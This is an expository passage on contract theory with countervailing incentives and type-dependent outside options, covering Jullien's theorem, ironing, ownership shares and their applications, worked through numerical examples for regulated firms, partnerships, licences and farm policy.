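To show that the shadow costs add up to 1, Attanasio and Pastorino suppose that every buyer's outside option gets worse by a small amount δ. The seller can then raise every price by δ without changing anyone's choice, so its payoff rises by δ. Martimort and Stole interpret γ(θ) similarly for types in the middle of the range. If only the outside options of types up to θ got worse by δ, the seller would gain γ(θ)δ.

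For the regulated firm, v becomes −θq and the principal's value S(q) takes the place of −c(q). The condition is then S′(q) = θ + (G − γ)/g. With the running example's S and uniform θ, this becomes

q = 3 − 2θ + γ.

We can check it against the earlier solutions. When the fixed cost was a straight line, the principal ordered 2.5 units from every firm between 1/4 and 3/4. That requires γ = 2θ − 1/2, which is 0 at 1/4 and 1 at 3/4, as it should be. In the dealer example, the surplus from one more unit is θ − q, G = (1 + θ)/2 and g = 1/2. For the excluded traders q = 0, so γ = θ + 1/2, which rises from 0 at −1/2 to 1 at 1/2.

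The table gives γ for these examples and for the family of fixed costs with curvature b from the last section.

| Example | Zero-rent types | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard firm, no fixed cost | θ = 1 | 0, then jumps to 1 at θ = 1 |
| Dealer and traders | −1/2 to 1/2 | 0, then θ + 1/2, then 1 |
| b = 0 | 1/4 to 3/4 | 0, then 2θ − 1/2, then 1 |
| b = 0.5 | 1/6 to 5/6 | 0, then 1.5θ − 0.25, then 1 |
| b = 1 | all | θ |
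| b = 1.5 | all | 1/4 + θ/2, with jumps of 1/4 at both ends |
| b = 3 | θ = 0 and θ = 1 | 1/2, with jumps of 1/2 at both ends |

At b = 1, γ equals G for every firm, which is why the principal reaches the first best.

### The theorem and its three assumptions

Jullien's Theorem 1, as Attanasio and Pastorino restate it, rests on three assumptions.

- Potential separation: if we fix γ at any number between 0 and 1 and solve the condition for every type, the quantity never moves with type in the direction that truth-telling forbids. For the firm, 3 − 2θ + γ falls with θ whatever the number, so the assumption holds. In general, it helps if G/g never falls and (1 − G)/g never rises.
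- Homogeneity: the agent's reservation utility is what it would get from some truthful menu, as if a rival principal had offered one. In the family of fixed costs, this means that b is at least 0.
- Full participation: the principal does best by serving every type, for which the earlier condition on the reservation menu is enough.

Under these assumptions there is exactly one optimal menu, and its quantity is continuous in θ. A menu that satisfies the incentive and participation constraints is optimal if and only if there is a γ that rises from 0 to 1, increases only at zero-rent types, and satisfies the first-order condition together with the menu. We can still guess where the zero-rent types are, but we can now check the guess by looking for such a γ.

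A quick way to use the theorem is to ask which γ would make the reservation quantity optimal. In the family of fixed costs, the reservation quantity is 2.5 − b(θ − 1/2). Setting this equal to 3 − 2θ + γ gives

γ = (2 − b)θ + (b − 1)/2.

Attanasio and Pastorino call this the reservation multiplier. They call the problem weakly convex if the multiplier rises with θ, which here means that b is below 2. The principal then holds firms at zero rent if their reservation multiplier is between 0 and 1, and sets γ to 0 for firms with lower θ and to 1 for firms with higher θ.

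The problem is highly convex if the reservation multiplier falls with θ, as it does at b = 3, where it equals 1 − θ. Holding all firms at zero rent would then require negative shadow costs in the middle, so the principal would gain by leaving the middle firms some rent. The guess that they earn none is therefore wrong. No participation constraint can bind inside the range, so γ must be constant there.

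The firms at the two ends both earn zero rent only if the orders have the same average as the reservation quantities. The orders average 2 + γ and the reservation quantities average F(0) − F(1) = 2.5, so the constant γ is 1/2. If the fixed cost fell by only 2.2 across the range, with the same curvature, γ would be 0.2. If it fell by 1.8, γ would have to be −0.2, but γ can't be negative. The firm at θ = 0 would then earn a positive rent, γ would stay at 0 until θ = 1, and the principal would order the standard quantities.

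Without homogeneity, a rising multiplier does not guarantee a valid solution. In the concave example, b = −1, a reservation multiplier of γ = 3θ − 1 rises from 0 at θ = 1/3 to 1 at θ = 2/3 and would leave a third of the firms at zero rent. But these firms would misreport θ, as we saw earlier. In the actual solution, only the firm at θ = 1/2 earns no rent, so γ jumps from 0 to 1 there, and the principal pools the firms around it.

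### Choosing the last firm to make each unit

Nöldeke and Samuelson find such pooled menus without optimal control, the technique Jullien and most other authors in this literature use to choose a whole function at once. They ask which type is the last to take each unit, rather than which quantity each type gets.

Consider the concave example again. Start by offering every firm 2.5 units for 3.125, which just covers the cost of the firm at θ = 1/2 and more than covers everyone else's. The principal can then treat each small change to this order as a separate purchase or sale:

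- Near 2.6 units, extra output is worth 0.4 per unit. If the principal pays p per unit for it, the firms with θ below p accept, and the principal gains (0.4 − p)p. The best price is 0.2.
- Near 2.4 units, output is worth 0.6 per unit. The principal can let firms skip it if they give up p per unit of their payment. The firms with θ above p accept, and the principal gains (p − 0.6)(1 − p). The best price is 0.8.

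With a standard order of 2.5 units, the two prices are 1/4 and 3/4. Firms between 1/4 and 3/4 accept neither offer and keep the standard order, like the traders inside the dealer's bid-ask spread. The standard order earns the principal 1.25 per firm, and the extra units and the skipped units each add 1/96, for the total of 61/48 we found earlier.

This works because a single payment determines whether every firm participates. If the payment for the standard order covers the cost of the firm that finds this order most expensive, every firm accepts. The principal can't pay less, because that firm is also the worst off under the final menu. Nöldeke and Samuelson call this the minmax property and prove that it holds whenever the agent's utility is quasiconvex in its type. The principal still has to choose the size of the standard order by comparing the payoff from each possible size, but this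 means choosing one number rather than a whole function.

The method also works under weaker assumptions about the principal's beliefs than potential separation. It is enough that the virtual surplus is strictly concave in quantity. For some beliefs, the best price jumps at some quantity, and the firms whose costs lie inside the jump form another pool.

The method fails when utility is strictly single-peaked in type, which happens here for b above 0. Several firms with different orders can then earn zero rent, so choosing a single payment is not enough to handle the participation constraints. Jullien's theorem covers these cases, and both approaches apply at b = 0.

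### Averaging out the wrong turns

Ironing, which Myerson used in his theory of auctions, is a more common way to handle a formula that makes the order increase with marginal cost at some point. In the concave example, the first-order condition is S′(q) = 2θ − γ. The right side is the firm's virtual marginal cost, which rises to 1 at θ = 1/2, drops to 0 and rises to 1 again. Ironing replaces it between θ = 1/4 and θ = 3/4 with its average over that interval, 1/2, and S′(q) = 1/2 gives the pooled order of 2.5. To find the interval, we can plot the running total of the virtual marginal cost and stretch a string tightly beneath the curve. The string is straight from 1/4 to 3/4, with slope 1/2.

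With type-dependent outside options, the principal has to find γ and iron at the same time. Kang and Watt (2024), in *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution*, do this for a government that offers subsidised housing to people who could instead rent privately at cost. People with stronger demand for housing gain more from renting privately, so their outside option is better. The government places a weight on each person's gains and another on public money, and it cannot hand out cash.

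Rent in this model is a running total of the differences between what each type gets from the programme's housing and from private housing, so the participation constraints require that this total never fall below a certain line. Economists call such restrictions majorization constraints. Kang and Watt say that Jullien fully solves the problem when every type gets a different quantity, but otherwise gives conditions the optimum must meet without constructing the optimum. They guess a formula for the multipliers in terms of the weights and the distribution, and use ironing to prove the guess is right.

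Their formula determines who stays in the private market. Suppose the government's weight on a person's dollar falls evenly from 2 for those with the lowest demand to 0 for those with the highest, and a dollar of public money has a weight of 1.2. If the ban on cash payments doesn't bind, the programme covers people up to the point where their average weight is 1.2, which is the lowest 80%. The other 20% rent privately and gain nothing from the programme. If the ban binds, the programme covers fewer people and gives those at the bottom a standard home for free.

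*Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution* (Kang and Watt, 2026), which replaces the earlier paper, adds programmes like food stamps, whose recipients can buy more of the good privately. A person with high demand can then take a subsidy meant for someone with low demand and buy the rest. The government must ensure that each type consumes at least as much as it would have bought privately, which is a limit on each quantity rather than on a running total. In the example above, the government should then not intervene at all, because any subsidy for one type also reaches everyone with higher demand, and the average weight of these people is never above 1.

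Ironing can also work when the principal cannot vary payments. In *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025), a firm divides two kinds of task among workers whose wages are fixed. Only the worker knows how burdensome each task is, and each worker's total burden cannot exceed a reservation level that can depend on the worker's type. The paper develops a graphical form of ironing that places no restriction on how this level varies with type, whereas a similar technique by Dworczak and Muir focuses on convex outside options. The firm first lets workers choose among assignments that give them exactly their reservation burden. Workers can then exchange one kind of task for the other at posted rates, and under a regularity condition the firm needs at most two rates.

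### When payoffs jump or kink

Jullien's theorem assumes that surplus changes smoothly with quantity, so it doesn't apply if, for instance, the seller has to pay for new capacity once a customer wants more than one unit. According to Martimort and Stole, earlier authors usually handled such problems by guessing which participation constraints bind and then using details specific to the model to solve the rest.

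Martimort and Stole keep γ but replace surplus with its concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never lies below it. A menu and a γ solve the problem if γ satisfies the usual rules, surplus touches the envelope at each type's quantity, and the first-order condition holds for some slope of the envelope at that quantity. The envelope has a range of slopes at a kink, so the same quantity can be optimal for many types. These conditions are sufficient as well as necessary because the principal's payoff is linear in the agent's rent.

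A jump can also come from the buyer's side. In one of their examples, buyers can split their purchases between a dominant firm and a more expensive rival with limited capacity. A buyer who orders little from the dominant firm makes up the shortfall from the rival, which lowers total surplus because the rival's goods cost more.

The theorem omits the constraint that quantity be monotone in type, so we have to check it separately. In the paper's example of the seller of digital services, the solution violates the first of the two conditions. If extra capacity costs 0.04, surplus lies below its envelope for quantities between 1 and about 1.28, but customers who would buy between about 1.08 and 1.28 units of the poorer version get exactly that much from the seller. The envelope would have the seller mix orders of 1 and 1.28 among these customers, but the seller can't do this with a truthful menu,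 because orders would have to go up and down as demand falls. The solution is also not quite optimal. The seller earns about 0.0004 more per customer if it starts the group that gets exactly one unit at about 1.12 instead of 1.08 and adjusts the discount and the smaller orders to match.

### When the best product differs by type

So far, rents have been non-monotone because outside options or fixed costs varied with type. *Screening with Product Mismatch* (Tan, 2026) shows that rent can also rise and fall when every buyer has the same outside option, if buyers disagree about which product is best.

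Tan's seller offers products numbered from 0 to 1, and product y costs cy to make. Each buyer wants one item, and its type θ is the number of its ideal product. It gets v(θ) from its ideal and less from anything else. For example, a highly configurable cloud service suits an expert but gives a beginner unnecessary work, while a simple preset plan restricts the expert. If the loss is k/2 times the squared distance between product and ideal, the envelope condition is

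U′(θ) = v′(θ) − k(θ − y).

A buyer with a slightly higher θ may value its ideal product more but is further from a basic product. Rent can therefore rise or fall with θ, depending on which product the seller assigns. In the Mussa and Rosen model, all buyers rank the products the same way, so rent can only rise with θ.

Suppose first that every buyer values its ideal product at 0.6, and let k = 3 and c = 0.75, with θ uniform between 0 and 1. Since higher-numbered products cost more, the first best gives buyers a product 0.25 below their ideal, or the basic product if their ideal is below 0.25. With this mismatch, the seller would have to leave rent to buyers with a lower θ, who are closer to that product and would take it for the same price. The seller therefore reduces the mismatch, and every served buyer above 0.25 gets its ideal product for 0.6 and earns no rent.

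The seller excludes buyers above θ = 0.8, because their ideal products cost more than 0.6 to make. A seller who knew θ would serve buyers up to 0.925, with a cheaper product than their ideal.

Now suppose that a buyer values its ideal product at θ, so buyers who want costlier products are also willing to pay more. Tan illustrates this case with the same values of k and c. The seller wants to stop buyers with a high θ from taking contracts meant for lower types. Moving a lower type's product further below its ideal helps because it makes the product an even worse fit for higher types. But if the seller ignored participation, it would move products so far below buyers' ideals that some buyers in the middle would refuse to buy.

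Tan solves for the products by constructing a multiplier on each participation constraint, as in the derivation of γ. In the example, the seller

- excludes buyers below about 0.21,
- sells the basic product to buyers between about 0.21 and 0.42, although it is the efficient choice only for those below 0.25, and
- holds buyers between about 0.51 and 0.92 at zero rent, with a different product for each type, always 1/3 below its ideal.

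At a distance of 1/3, the two terms in the envelope condition cancel, so rent stays at zero. Rent is positive for θ between 0.21 and 0.51, peaks at θ = 1/3, and rises again above θ = 0.92. The multiplier γ jumps to about 0.59 at the lowest buyer served, stays there until rent returns to zero, and then rises with θ, reaching 1 at θ = 0.92.

When all buyers value their ideal product equally, a stronger dislike of mismatch (a higher k) therefore makes them more expensive to satisfy, and the seller serves the same number or fewer. When value rises with θ, a higher k makes the basic product less attractive to high types, so the seller leaves them less rent and serves more buyers.

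Tan proves that the seller never excludes middle types in either case. If some were excluded, the seller could offer each of them a contract priced at the most that buyer would pay. The contract would be for the buyer's ideal product in the first case and for the product 1/3 below it in the second. Each of these contracts makes a profit, and no other buyer gains by taking it. The regulator facing a fixed cost of 4.42 − 2.5θ excluded its middle firms because contracts of this kind would have lost money.

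## Creating or removing the second incentive on purpose

In the earlier examples, the second incentive to lie came from a fixed cost or an outside option that the principal could not change. Sometimes, though, the principal can choose what the agent gives up by signing. If a lie benefits the agent in one way and hurts it in another, the principal can leave it less rent.

### Dividing a plant between regulator and firm

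Suppose a plant can make 3 units. Regulated customers value q of them at S(q) = 3q − q²/2, as in the running example, and the firm earns θ per unit in an unregulated market on any capacity that does not serve them. Only the firm knows θ, which is uniform between 0 and 1. Each regulated unit costs the firm θ in lost profit, so the first-best regulated output is again 3 − θ.

If the firm owns the whole plant, the regulator has to buy every unit from it. As in the standard model, every firm then overstates θ by exaggerating what it could earn elsewhere. If the regulator owns the whole plant, the firm has to rent any capacity it wants for the unregulated market, so every firm understates θ to get a lower rental price.

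Now suppose the firm owns half a unit and the regulator the other 2.5. Without an agreement, regulated customers get 2.5 units, so this is the reservation quantity for every type. A firm with a high θ wants to rent more capacity, so it understates θ. A firm with a low θ wants to rent out its half unit to the regulator, so it overstates θ. If the regulator offered the first-best trades at the reported θ per unit, no firm could gain more than 1/16 by lying. When the firm owned the whole plant, it could gain 2 at θ = 0.

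The optimal orders are the same as when the fixed cost fell in a straight line. The table compares four ways of dividing the plant.

| Capacity the firm owns | How firms misreport θ | Average rent | Average surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all understate | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | some understate, some overstate | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | all overstate | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 3 | all overstate | 0.833 | 0.167 |

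A regulator who owns the whole plant would still lower its own payoff by about 0.188 if it gave half a unit away, because it would have to compensate the firm for capacity that the regulator used to own. This agrees with the earlier result that a better outside option for the agent never helps the principal.

The regulator gains only if it can charge for the half unit before the firm learns θ. The half unit raises the firm's average earnings by about 0.219, so the firm would pay up to that much, which could leave the regulator 0.031 ahead. This gain is the surplus that the better division saves. Once the firm knows θ, a firm with θ = 0 would pay only 0.0625, so a regulator that wanted every type to buy could not charge more than that.

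A regulator that could also commit to the later terms before the firm learned θ would not need to divide the plant, because it could sell the firm the whole project for a fixed fee and reach the first best, as in the standard model. Dividing the plant is useful when the two sides can settle ownership early but must bargain over output later.

### Rules that vary only in exceptional cases

In Lewis and Sappington's paper on inflexible rules, the principal creates the countervailing incentives by giving the agent a critical factor of production in advance. Standard terms then arise even though the model has no transaction costs or bounded rationality.

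In the plant example, the standard term is that the firm keeps its half unit and trades nothing. With the earlier family of fixed costs, a pool in which nobody earns rent arose only when the fixed cost was exactly a straight line, which looked like a coincidence. When the agent owns a fixed amount of something, such a pool arises automatically, because every type's alternative to trading is to keep the same amount.

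Lewis and Sappington apply their result to three settings, including the regulation of a firm that also sells in unregulated markets, as in the plant example.

Another example is labour contracts that restrict a worker's mobility. Three days of a worker's week replace the plant, and θ is what the worker could earn elsewhere per day. A worker who is free to leave exaggerates outside offers to get a raise. A worker who needs the employer's permission for any outside work understates what that work would pay, so that the employer will ask less for its consent. A worker with a right to half a day of outside work has some reason to exaggerate and some reason to understate. The employer's best contract then has a standard working week, with exceptions for workers whose outside offers are very good or very bad.

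The third setting is legal contracts that provide for renegotiation. Suppose a buyer and a supplier sign an order for 2.5 units before the supplier learns its marginal cost θ, and the order stands unless both agree to change it. The buyer's best later offers are the same two as for the standard order, at prices of 1/4 and 3/4 per unit. A supplier whose cost is between these prices accepts neither offer, so the original order stays in force half the time, although almost every supplier could gain from some change if the buyer knew its cost.

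The usual explanation for standard terms is that drafting and bargaining are expensive. These costs can produce the same amount of rigidity as private information. If both sides knew θ, and changing the order cost them 1/32, they would also leave it alone exactly when θ was between 1/4 and 3/4. The two explanations predict different output outside that range. With a cost of changing the contract, the parties make no small changes, so a supplier with θ = 0.2 goes straight to its first-best output of 2.8. With private information, changes grow from zero as θ moves outside the range, and the same supplier makes only 2.6. Cheaper drafting would also make contracts more flexible if drafting costs caused the rigidity, but not if private information did.

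Many tiny amendments would favour Lewis and Sappington's account, while contracts that either stay the same or change a lot would favour transaction costs. Their account also requires one side to have private information relevant to the term in question, so it explains little about boilerplate on notices or governing law, where neither side has much private information and the cost of drafting is a better explanation.

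### Ownership shares in a partnership

The division of an asset also matters when there is no principal. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, asked when partners who jointly own an asset can transfer it to whoever values it most. Each partner's value is private, each can insist on keeping its share, and no outsider adds money.

Suppose there are two partners whose values for the whole asset are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. One owns a share r and the other owns 1 − r. If the asset always goes to the partner with the higher value, a partner with value θ gets it with probability θ. Its rent is what it gets beyond the value of its share, rθ, so the envelope condition is

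U′(θ) = θ − r.

Rent is therefore lowest at θ = r. A partner with a higher value expects to buy and would like to understate that value, while one with a lower value expects to sell and would like to overstate it. At θ = r, a partner's expected final share equals its initial share, so it has no reason to lie in either direction.

If the partner at θ = r gets no rent, a partner with value θ must get (θ − r)²/2. The average is (r³ + (1 − r)³)/6, and the other partner's average rent is the same. Together, truth-telling requires a total rent of

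(r³ + (1 − r)³)/3 = 1/12 + (1/2 − r)².

The money has to come from the gains from trade. The higher of the two values is 2/3 on average, and without trade the asset is worth 1/2 on average to its owners, so the average gain is 1/6. The partners can dissolve the partnership efficiently if (1/2 − r)² is at most 1/12, that is, if r is between about 0.21 and 0.79.

The required rent is 1/12 with equal shares, half the gains from trade, and 1/3 with a single owner, twice the gains. A sole owner can only sell and the other party can only buy, so each has an incentive to lie in only one direction, and nothing offsets it. Cramton and colleagues prove that equal shares always allow efficient dissolution and sole ownership never does, for any number of partners whose values come from the same distribution. The result on sole ownership extends an earlier one by Myerson and Satterthwaite for one buyer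 and one seller.

They also describe a bidding game that works whenever efficient dissolution is possible. With two partners, the higher bidder gets the asset, and each partner pays their own bid and receives the other's. In the uniform case, a partner with value θ bids θ²/2. If one partner owns three quarters of the asset, the minority partner first pays the majority partner 1/8, because the bidding rules are the same for both partners regardless of their shares. Without this side-payment, the game would work only if neither partner owned more than about 58%.

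A common buy-out clause, in which one partner names a price and the other decides whether to buy or sell at it, does worse because the first partner generally does not name its true value. The asset can then go to the partner who values it less.

Cramton and colleagues began with the Federal Communications Commission's plan to give out cellular telephone licences by lottery. The winner is a sole owner, so later resale cannot be fully efficient. Before the draw, each of n applicants in effect owns 1/n of the licence, so they would do better to pool their chances and use the bidding game to decide who gets it. Cramton and colleagues suggest that the advantage of roughly equal shares may also influence how people form partnerships.

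### Lies that pay in one case and cost in another

A principal can offset an agent's incentive to lie by changing what it measures, without giving the agent an asset. Bontems and Bourgeon (2000), in *Creating countervailing incentives through the choice of instruments*, compare paying an agent for output with paying for input. If both schemes favour the same types, one scheme is better for every type, but if they rank the types in opposite orders, the principal always gains by using both.

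Suppose a client hires a programmer who is either fast or slow. The fast one writes two modules an hour and could earn 3 an hour elsewhere, so a module costs 1.5. The slow one writes one module an hour and could earn 2, so a module costs 2. If the client pays by the module, the fast programmer can claim to be slow and gain 0.5 on each. If the client pays by the hour, the slow programmer can claim to be fast and gain 1 an hour.

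The client can instead offer a choice between pay of 2 an hour and 1.5 a module. The fast programmer would lose 1 an hour on the first contract, and the slow one would lose 0.5 a module on the second. Each takes the other contract and earns no rent.

With a range of programmers, those on the same kind of contract can still imitate each other, so some rent remains. Bontems and Bourgeon find that the principal still does better by letting the agent choose the instrument than by imposing one. If the principal can choose the instrument at random, with odds that depend on the agent's report, it can reach the first best, because an agent who lies gains under one instrument but loses at least as much under the other.

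The principal's own private information can have a similar effect. *Informed Principal and Countervailing Incentives* (Fleckinger, 2007) studies a principal who privately knows how much it needs the good. Suppose an efficient firm has a marginal cost of 1 and an inefficient firm has one of 2, but the efficient firm's plant costs 17 more. A principal with a great need wants 19 units from the efficient firm or 18 from the inefficient one, while a principal with a small need wants 16 or 12.

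If the firm knows that the need is great, an efficient firm can gain 1 by claiming to be inefficient, because it saves 18 on running costs and loses 17 on the plant. If the firm knows that the need is small, an inefficient firm can gain 1 by claiming to be efficient, because it collects 17 for a plant it does not have and loses 16 on running costs.

Now suppose the firm has to report its type when it thinks both needs are equally likely. By lying, the efficient firm would save 15 on average but lose 17, and the inefficient firm would collect 17 but lose 17.5. So neither lies, and the principal gets its preferred quantity at cost in both cases. Maskin and Tirole had shown that, with private values and a risk-neutral agent, a principal neither gains nor loses by keeping such information to itself. Fleckinger's example departs from their assumption that one type of agent is more efficient at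 every quantity.

### Designing the agent's rights

In the plant example, the party that divided the asset also wrote the later contract. Dworczak and Muir (2024), in *A mechanism-design approach to property rights*, separate the two roles. A designer first gives an agent a menu of rights over a resource. The agent then decides whether to make an investment that raises the resource's value to the agent. Finally, a principal, whose aims may differ from the designer's, offers terms that the agent can refuse in favour of any right on the menu. The designer and the principal may also be the same regulator at different dates, with budget pressure making it care more about revenue by the later date.

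Suppose a radio licence is worth θ to its current holder and 0.2 to the next-best user, where θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The regulator who sets the final terms values a dollar of revenue as much as a dollar of surplus.

- If the holder has no rights, the regulator charges 0.4 for renewal. Holders between 0.2 and 0.4 lose the licence although they value it more than the next user does.
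- If the holder owns the licence outright, the regulator offers to buy it back for about 0.067. Holders between 0.067 and 0.2 keep the licence although the next user values it more.
- If the holder has the right to renew at a price of 0.2, all holders above 0.2 renew and the rest give up the licence, which is efficient.

The third right is an option-to-own, which works here because its price is between 0.067 and 0.4. At a lower price, the regulator would pay some holders to give up the option, and at a higher price it would undercut the option with its own offer of 0.4.

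Owning half the spectrum outright creates countervailing incentives like those in the plant example. Holders below 0.067 sell their half, holders above 0.4 buy the other half, and everyone in between keeps exactly half and earns no rent beyond it.

The two limits, 0.067 and 0.4, are the same for every menu of rights, which is the main step in Dworczak and Muir's proof that a simple menu is enough. The outcome when the holder owns half is the average of the outcomes under full ownership and no rights. Any other menu is likewise a mixture of options-to-own at different prices, so the designer's payoff is an average of the payoffs from those options, and the best single option does at least as well.

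This argument assumes that the designer does not need to encourage investment. If the designer does, the optimal menu may need a second right, but never a third. When a court can verify the investment, the second right is a cash payment for making it. When nobody can verify it, cash does not help, because the agent would collect the money whether or not it invested. The designer instead offers a share of the resource, or a chance of getting it, because these are worth more to an agent whose investment has raised the resource's value.

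Dworczak and Muir find similar terms in practice. Commercial tenants in the United Kingdom have a statutory right to renew their leases, and governments sometimes promise vaccine developers a guaranteed price per dose. In their model, the best contract with a developer combines such a price with a lump sum if the government can verify that the vaccine works. The development cost affects the lump sum but not the price.

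Augias and Uhe (2025), in *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, also arrive at an option-to-own in a simpler setting without investment. Their method is different and works directly with the set of possible rent functions.

Dworczak and Muir assume that the principal always makes the final offer, even when the agent owns the resource outright, and their results depend on this. In many private deals, ownership would also improve the agent's bargaining position, and the best right might then be different. Dworczak and Muir also take the agent as given, so they do not address who should receive the rights.

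### When the agent can lie in only one direction

A principal can also remove one of the two temptations, for instance by verifying some claims. In *Unidirectional Incentive Compatibility*, Krähmer and Strausz (2024) study a firm that can exaggerate its cost but cannot understate it. A firm that won a contract by understating its costs might go bankrupt and so reveal the lie.

This changes which menus induce truthful reports. Output no longer has to fall as cost rises, because the principal can pay a low-cost firm generously without worrying that a high-cost firm will claim the same contract. Rent also no longer has a fixed slope, since it must fall fast enough with θ to stop firms from overstating their costs but can fall faster.

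In the standard model, blocking understatement doesn't help the principal, because no firm wants to understate its cost. Blocking overstatement would give the principal the first best with no rent. With countervailing incentives, blocking either lie helps, but blocking only one doesn't achieve the first best with no rent.

For the regulated firm with the concave fixed cost F(θ) = 3 − 2θ − θ²/2, private information cost the principal 0.0625 on average when firms could either overstate or understate θ. If firms cannot understate θ, the principal can keep the same orders and pay every firm with θ above 1/2 just enough to get it to sign. That saves half of the average rent and cuts the loss to about 0.036.

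The principal can do better by changing the orders as well. It no longer needs extra output from high-cost firms, which served only to stop other firms from understating. If output still must not rise with θ, the best orders are 3 − 2θ for θ up to about 0.29, 2.41 from there to about 0.59, and the first-best 3 − θ above that. All firms with θ above about 0.41 earn no rent, and the loss falls to about 0.029.

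Krähmer and Strausz show that even this menu is not quite optimal when θ is uniform. Firms with θ just below 0.41 would gain nothing by claiming a slightly higher cost and would lose by claiming a much higher one. The principal can therefore cut the orders around 0.41 and raise them again for firms with higher costs. Output then rises with θ over a short range, which would be impossible if firms could lie in both directions. In this example, their dip adds less than 0.00001 to the principal's average payoff. Most of the benefit comes from no longer paying rent to high-cost firms, and the principal would pay up to about 0.034 per firm for a test that exposed every understated cost.

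## Applications, and evidence from food prices in rural Mexico

Economists have applied these models to electricity networks, overstaffed public firms, polluting farms and village shops. Attanasio and Pastorino's work on village shops is the most empirical, because they estimate the multiplier γ from what Mexican households paid for food.

### Customers who can leave a network

A large electricity user can sometimes leave the grid and generate its own power. Laffont and Tirole (1990), in *Optimal Bypass and Cream Skimming*, studied how a regulator should respond. Leaving has a fixed cost but lowers the cost of each unit, so it is most attractive to the heaviest users, who therefore have a better outside option than light users.

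Suppose a unit costs 3 to supply over the network. A customer who leaves the network pays 13 for equipment and 1 per unit. Heavy users value q units at 8q − q²/2 and light users at 6q − q²/2. The two types are equally common, and the network cannot tell them apart. A heavy user can get a net surplus of 11.5 by leaving, while a light user would lose 0.5, so light users never leave.

A network that knew each customer's type would sell the heavy user 5 units for 16, leaving it exactly as well off as with its outside option, and the light user 3 units for 13.5. If the network offered both deals without knowing types, a light user could gain 1.5 by taking the heavy user's deal. Without the threat of bypass, the heavy user would instead be tempted to take the light user's deal.

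The network's best response is to sell the heavy user 5.75 units for about 17.97. A light user gains nothing from this larger bundle. The heavy user values the last unit at only 2.25, less than the 3 it costs to supply. This fits Laffont and Tirole's finding that pricing below marginal cost can be optimal.

If the equipment cost 12.25, the heavy user could get 12.25 by leaving, and the network could create a surplus of 12.5 by serving that user. But keeping the user would require such a large bundle that the network would lose 0.25, so it lets the user leave. Laffont and Martimort describe a network that, as it becomes less efficient, first distorts its prices to keep these customers and eventually lets them leave. Laffont and Tirole find that too many of the best customers leave if nobody regulates access to the bypass technology. Banning bypass can raise or lower the regulated firm's rent.

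The distortion depends on what the regulator does not know. *Regulating Bypass*, a paper from Stanford's business school, assumes the regulator is uncertain about a customer's reservation price. Under the optimal policy in this model, everyone pays marginal cost per unit, and only the fixed charge varies, according to how likely each group is to leave. Changing the size of the bundle separates customers only if they value an extra unit differently.

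### Workers whom a public firm wants to lose

Jeon and Laffont (1999), in *The Efficient Mechanism for Downsizing the Public Sector*, give each worker two reservation utilities that depend on type, one from keeping the present job and one that the worker expects from the private sector. The government offers a menu of payments and probabilities of staying.

Suppose a public firm pays everyone 7. The job costs an efficient worker 2 in effort and an inefficient worker 6, so they gain 5 and 1 respectively. In the private sector, the efficient worker would gain 1 and the inefficient worker nothing.

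Suppose also that a government that knew each worker's type would dismiss all the inefficient workers and a random half of the efficient ones. It would pay each inefficient worker 1 to leave. An efficient worker would need an average of 5.5 in wages and severance to be as well off as before. An inefficient worker who claimed to be efficient would receive the same average of 5.5 and have a one-half chance of keeping the job. The expected cost of working would be 3, leaving the worker with an average of 2.5 instead of 1.

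The inefficient workers are therefore the ones who lie, because they want compensation for losing a job that is worth less to them than to an efficient worker. The government can make the lie less attractive by keeping more of the efficient workers. If it keeps 60% of them, their average payment rises to 5.8, but the inefficient worker's gain from lying falls by 0.3. Laffont and Martimort conclude that private information reduces downsizing.

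The result also holds if efficient workers have much better prospects elsewhere. If an efficient worker could gain 4.5 in the private sector, the social cost of keeping that worker would be 6.5 (2 in effort and 4.5 in lost opportunities), compared with 6 for an inefficient worker. The government would then want the efficient workers to leave first, and they would be the ones with an incentive to lie.

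### Polluters with political influence

Governments often subsidise industries that they would also like to pollute less. In *Politics, Public Bads, and Private Information* (2005) and the published article, *Optimal environmental regulation of politically influential sectors with asymmetric information* (2008), Sheriff assumes that such an industry is powerful enough to impose two conditions. Every firm must earn at least a minimum income, and no firm can be forced to cut its emissions. A firm's reservation utility is therefore the larger of the minimum income and its profit without regulation.

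The two conditions give firms opposite incentives to misreport their profitability. A firm seeking income support gains by understating it, while one seeking compensation for polluting less gains by overstating it, because a more profitable firm gives up more by cutting pollution. Sheriff's main example is American farm policy, which at the time ran income support and payments for retiring land as separate programmes. A farm could understate its profitability to one and overstate it to the other. If a single contract covers both, the farm has to choose between understating and overstating.

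Sheriff adds that which temptation is stronger depends on the price of the firm's output. Suppose a farm of type θ earns θ from its land in a bad year and 3θ in a good year, and the two are equally likely. The government guarantees an income of 2 and asks the farm to retire a quarter of its land.

| Type | Payment needed, bad year | Payment needed, good year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
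| θ = 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 |

In a bad year, less productive farms need more money, so every farm wants to look unproductive. In a good year, more productive farms need more money, so every farm wants to look productive. If farms have to sign a contract before they know the price, the two incentives cancel, and no farm gains by lying about its productivity.

The incentives to overstate and understate θ cancel only if the farm retires exactly a quarter of its land. If the contract required half, the θ = 1.6 farm would need 1.8 on average and the θ = 1 farm 1.5, so farms would overstate θ. If it required a tenth, they would understate it. A quarter is therefore the reservation quantity for every farm with θ between 2/3 and 2, as it would be if each farm owned a fixed asset. The government then has a reason to move farms' land retirement towards a quarter and to set it at exactly a quarter for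 some farms, which leaves them no rent. Sheriff finds that signing the contract before the price is known can remove the incentive to lie for a wide range of firms, even though they are risk-neutral.

### Different outside options without a second incentive

Outside options that differ by type do not always cause a problem. Laffont and Martimort consider a domestic firm that could move abroad and sell at the world price. Its cost of producing q units is θq²/2, and the home regulator can import whatever the firm doesn't supply.

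Let the world price be 12, and let θ be 2 or 3. The regulator wants each firm to produce until its marginal cost equals 12, which means 6 units from the efficient firm and 4 from the inefficient one. The firms would produce the same quantities abroad, where they would earn 36 and 24. The regulator can pay 12 per unit. The efficient firm would earn only 32 by posing as the inefficient one, and the inefficient firm would earn only 18 by posing as the efficient one, so neither lies.

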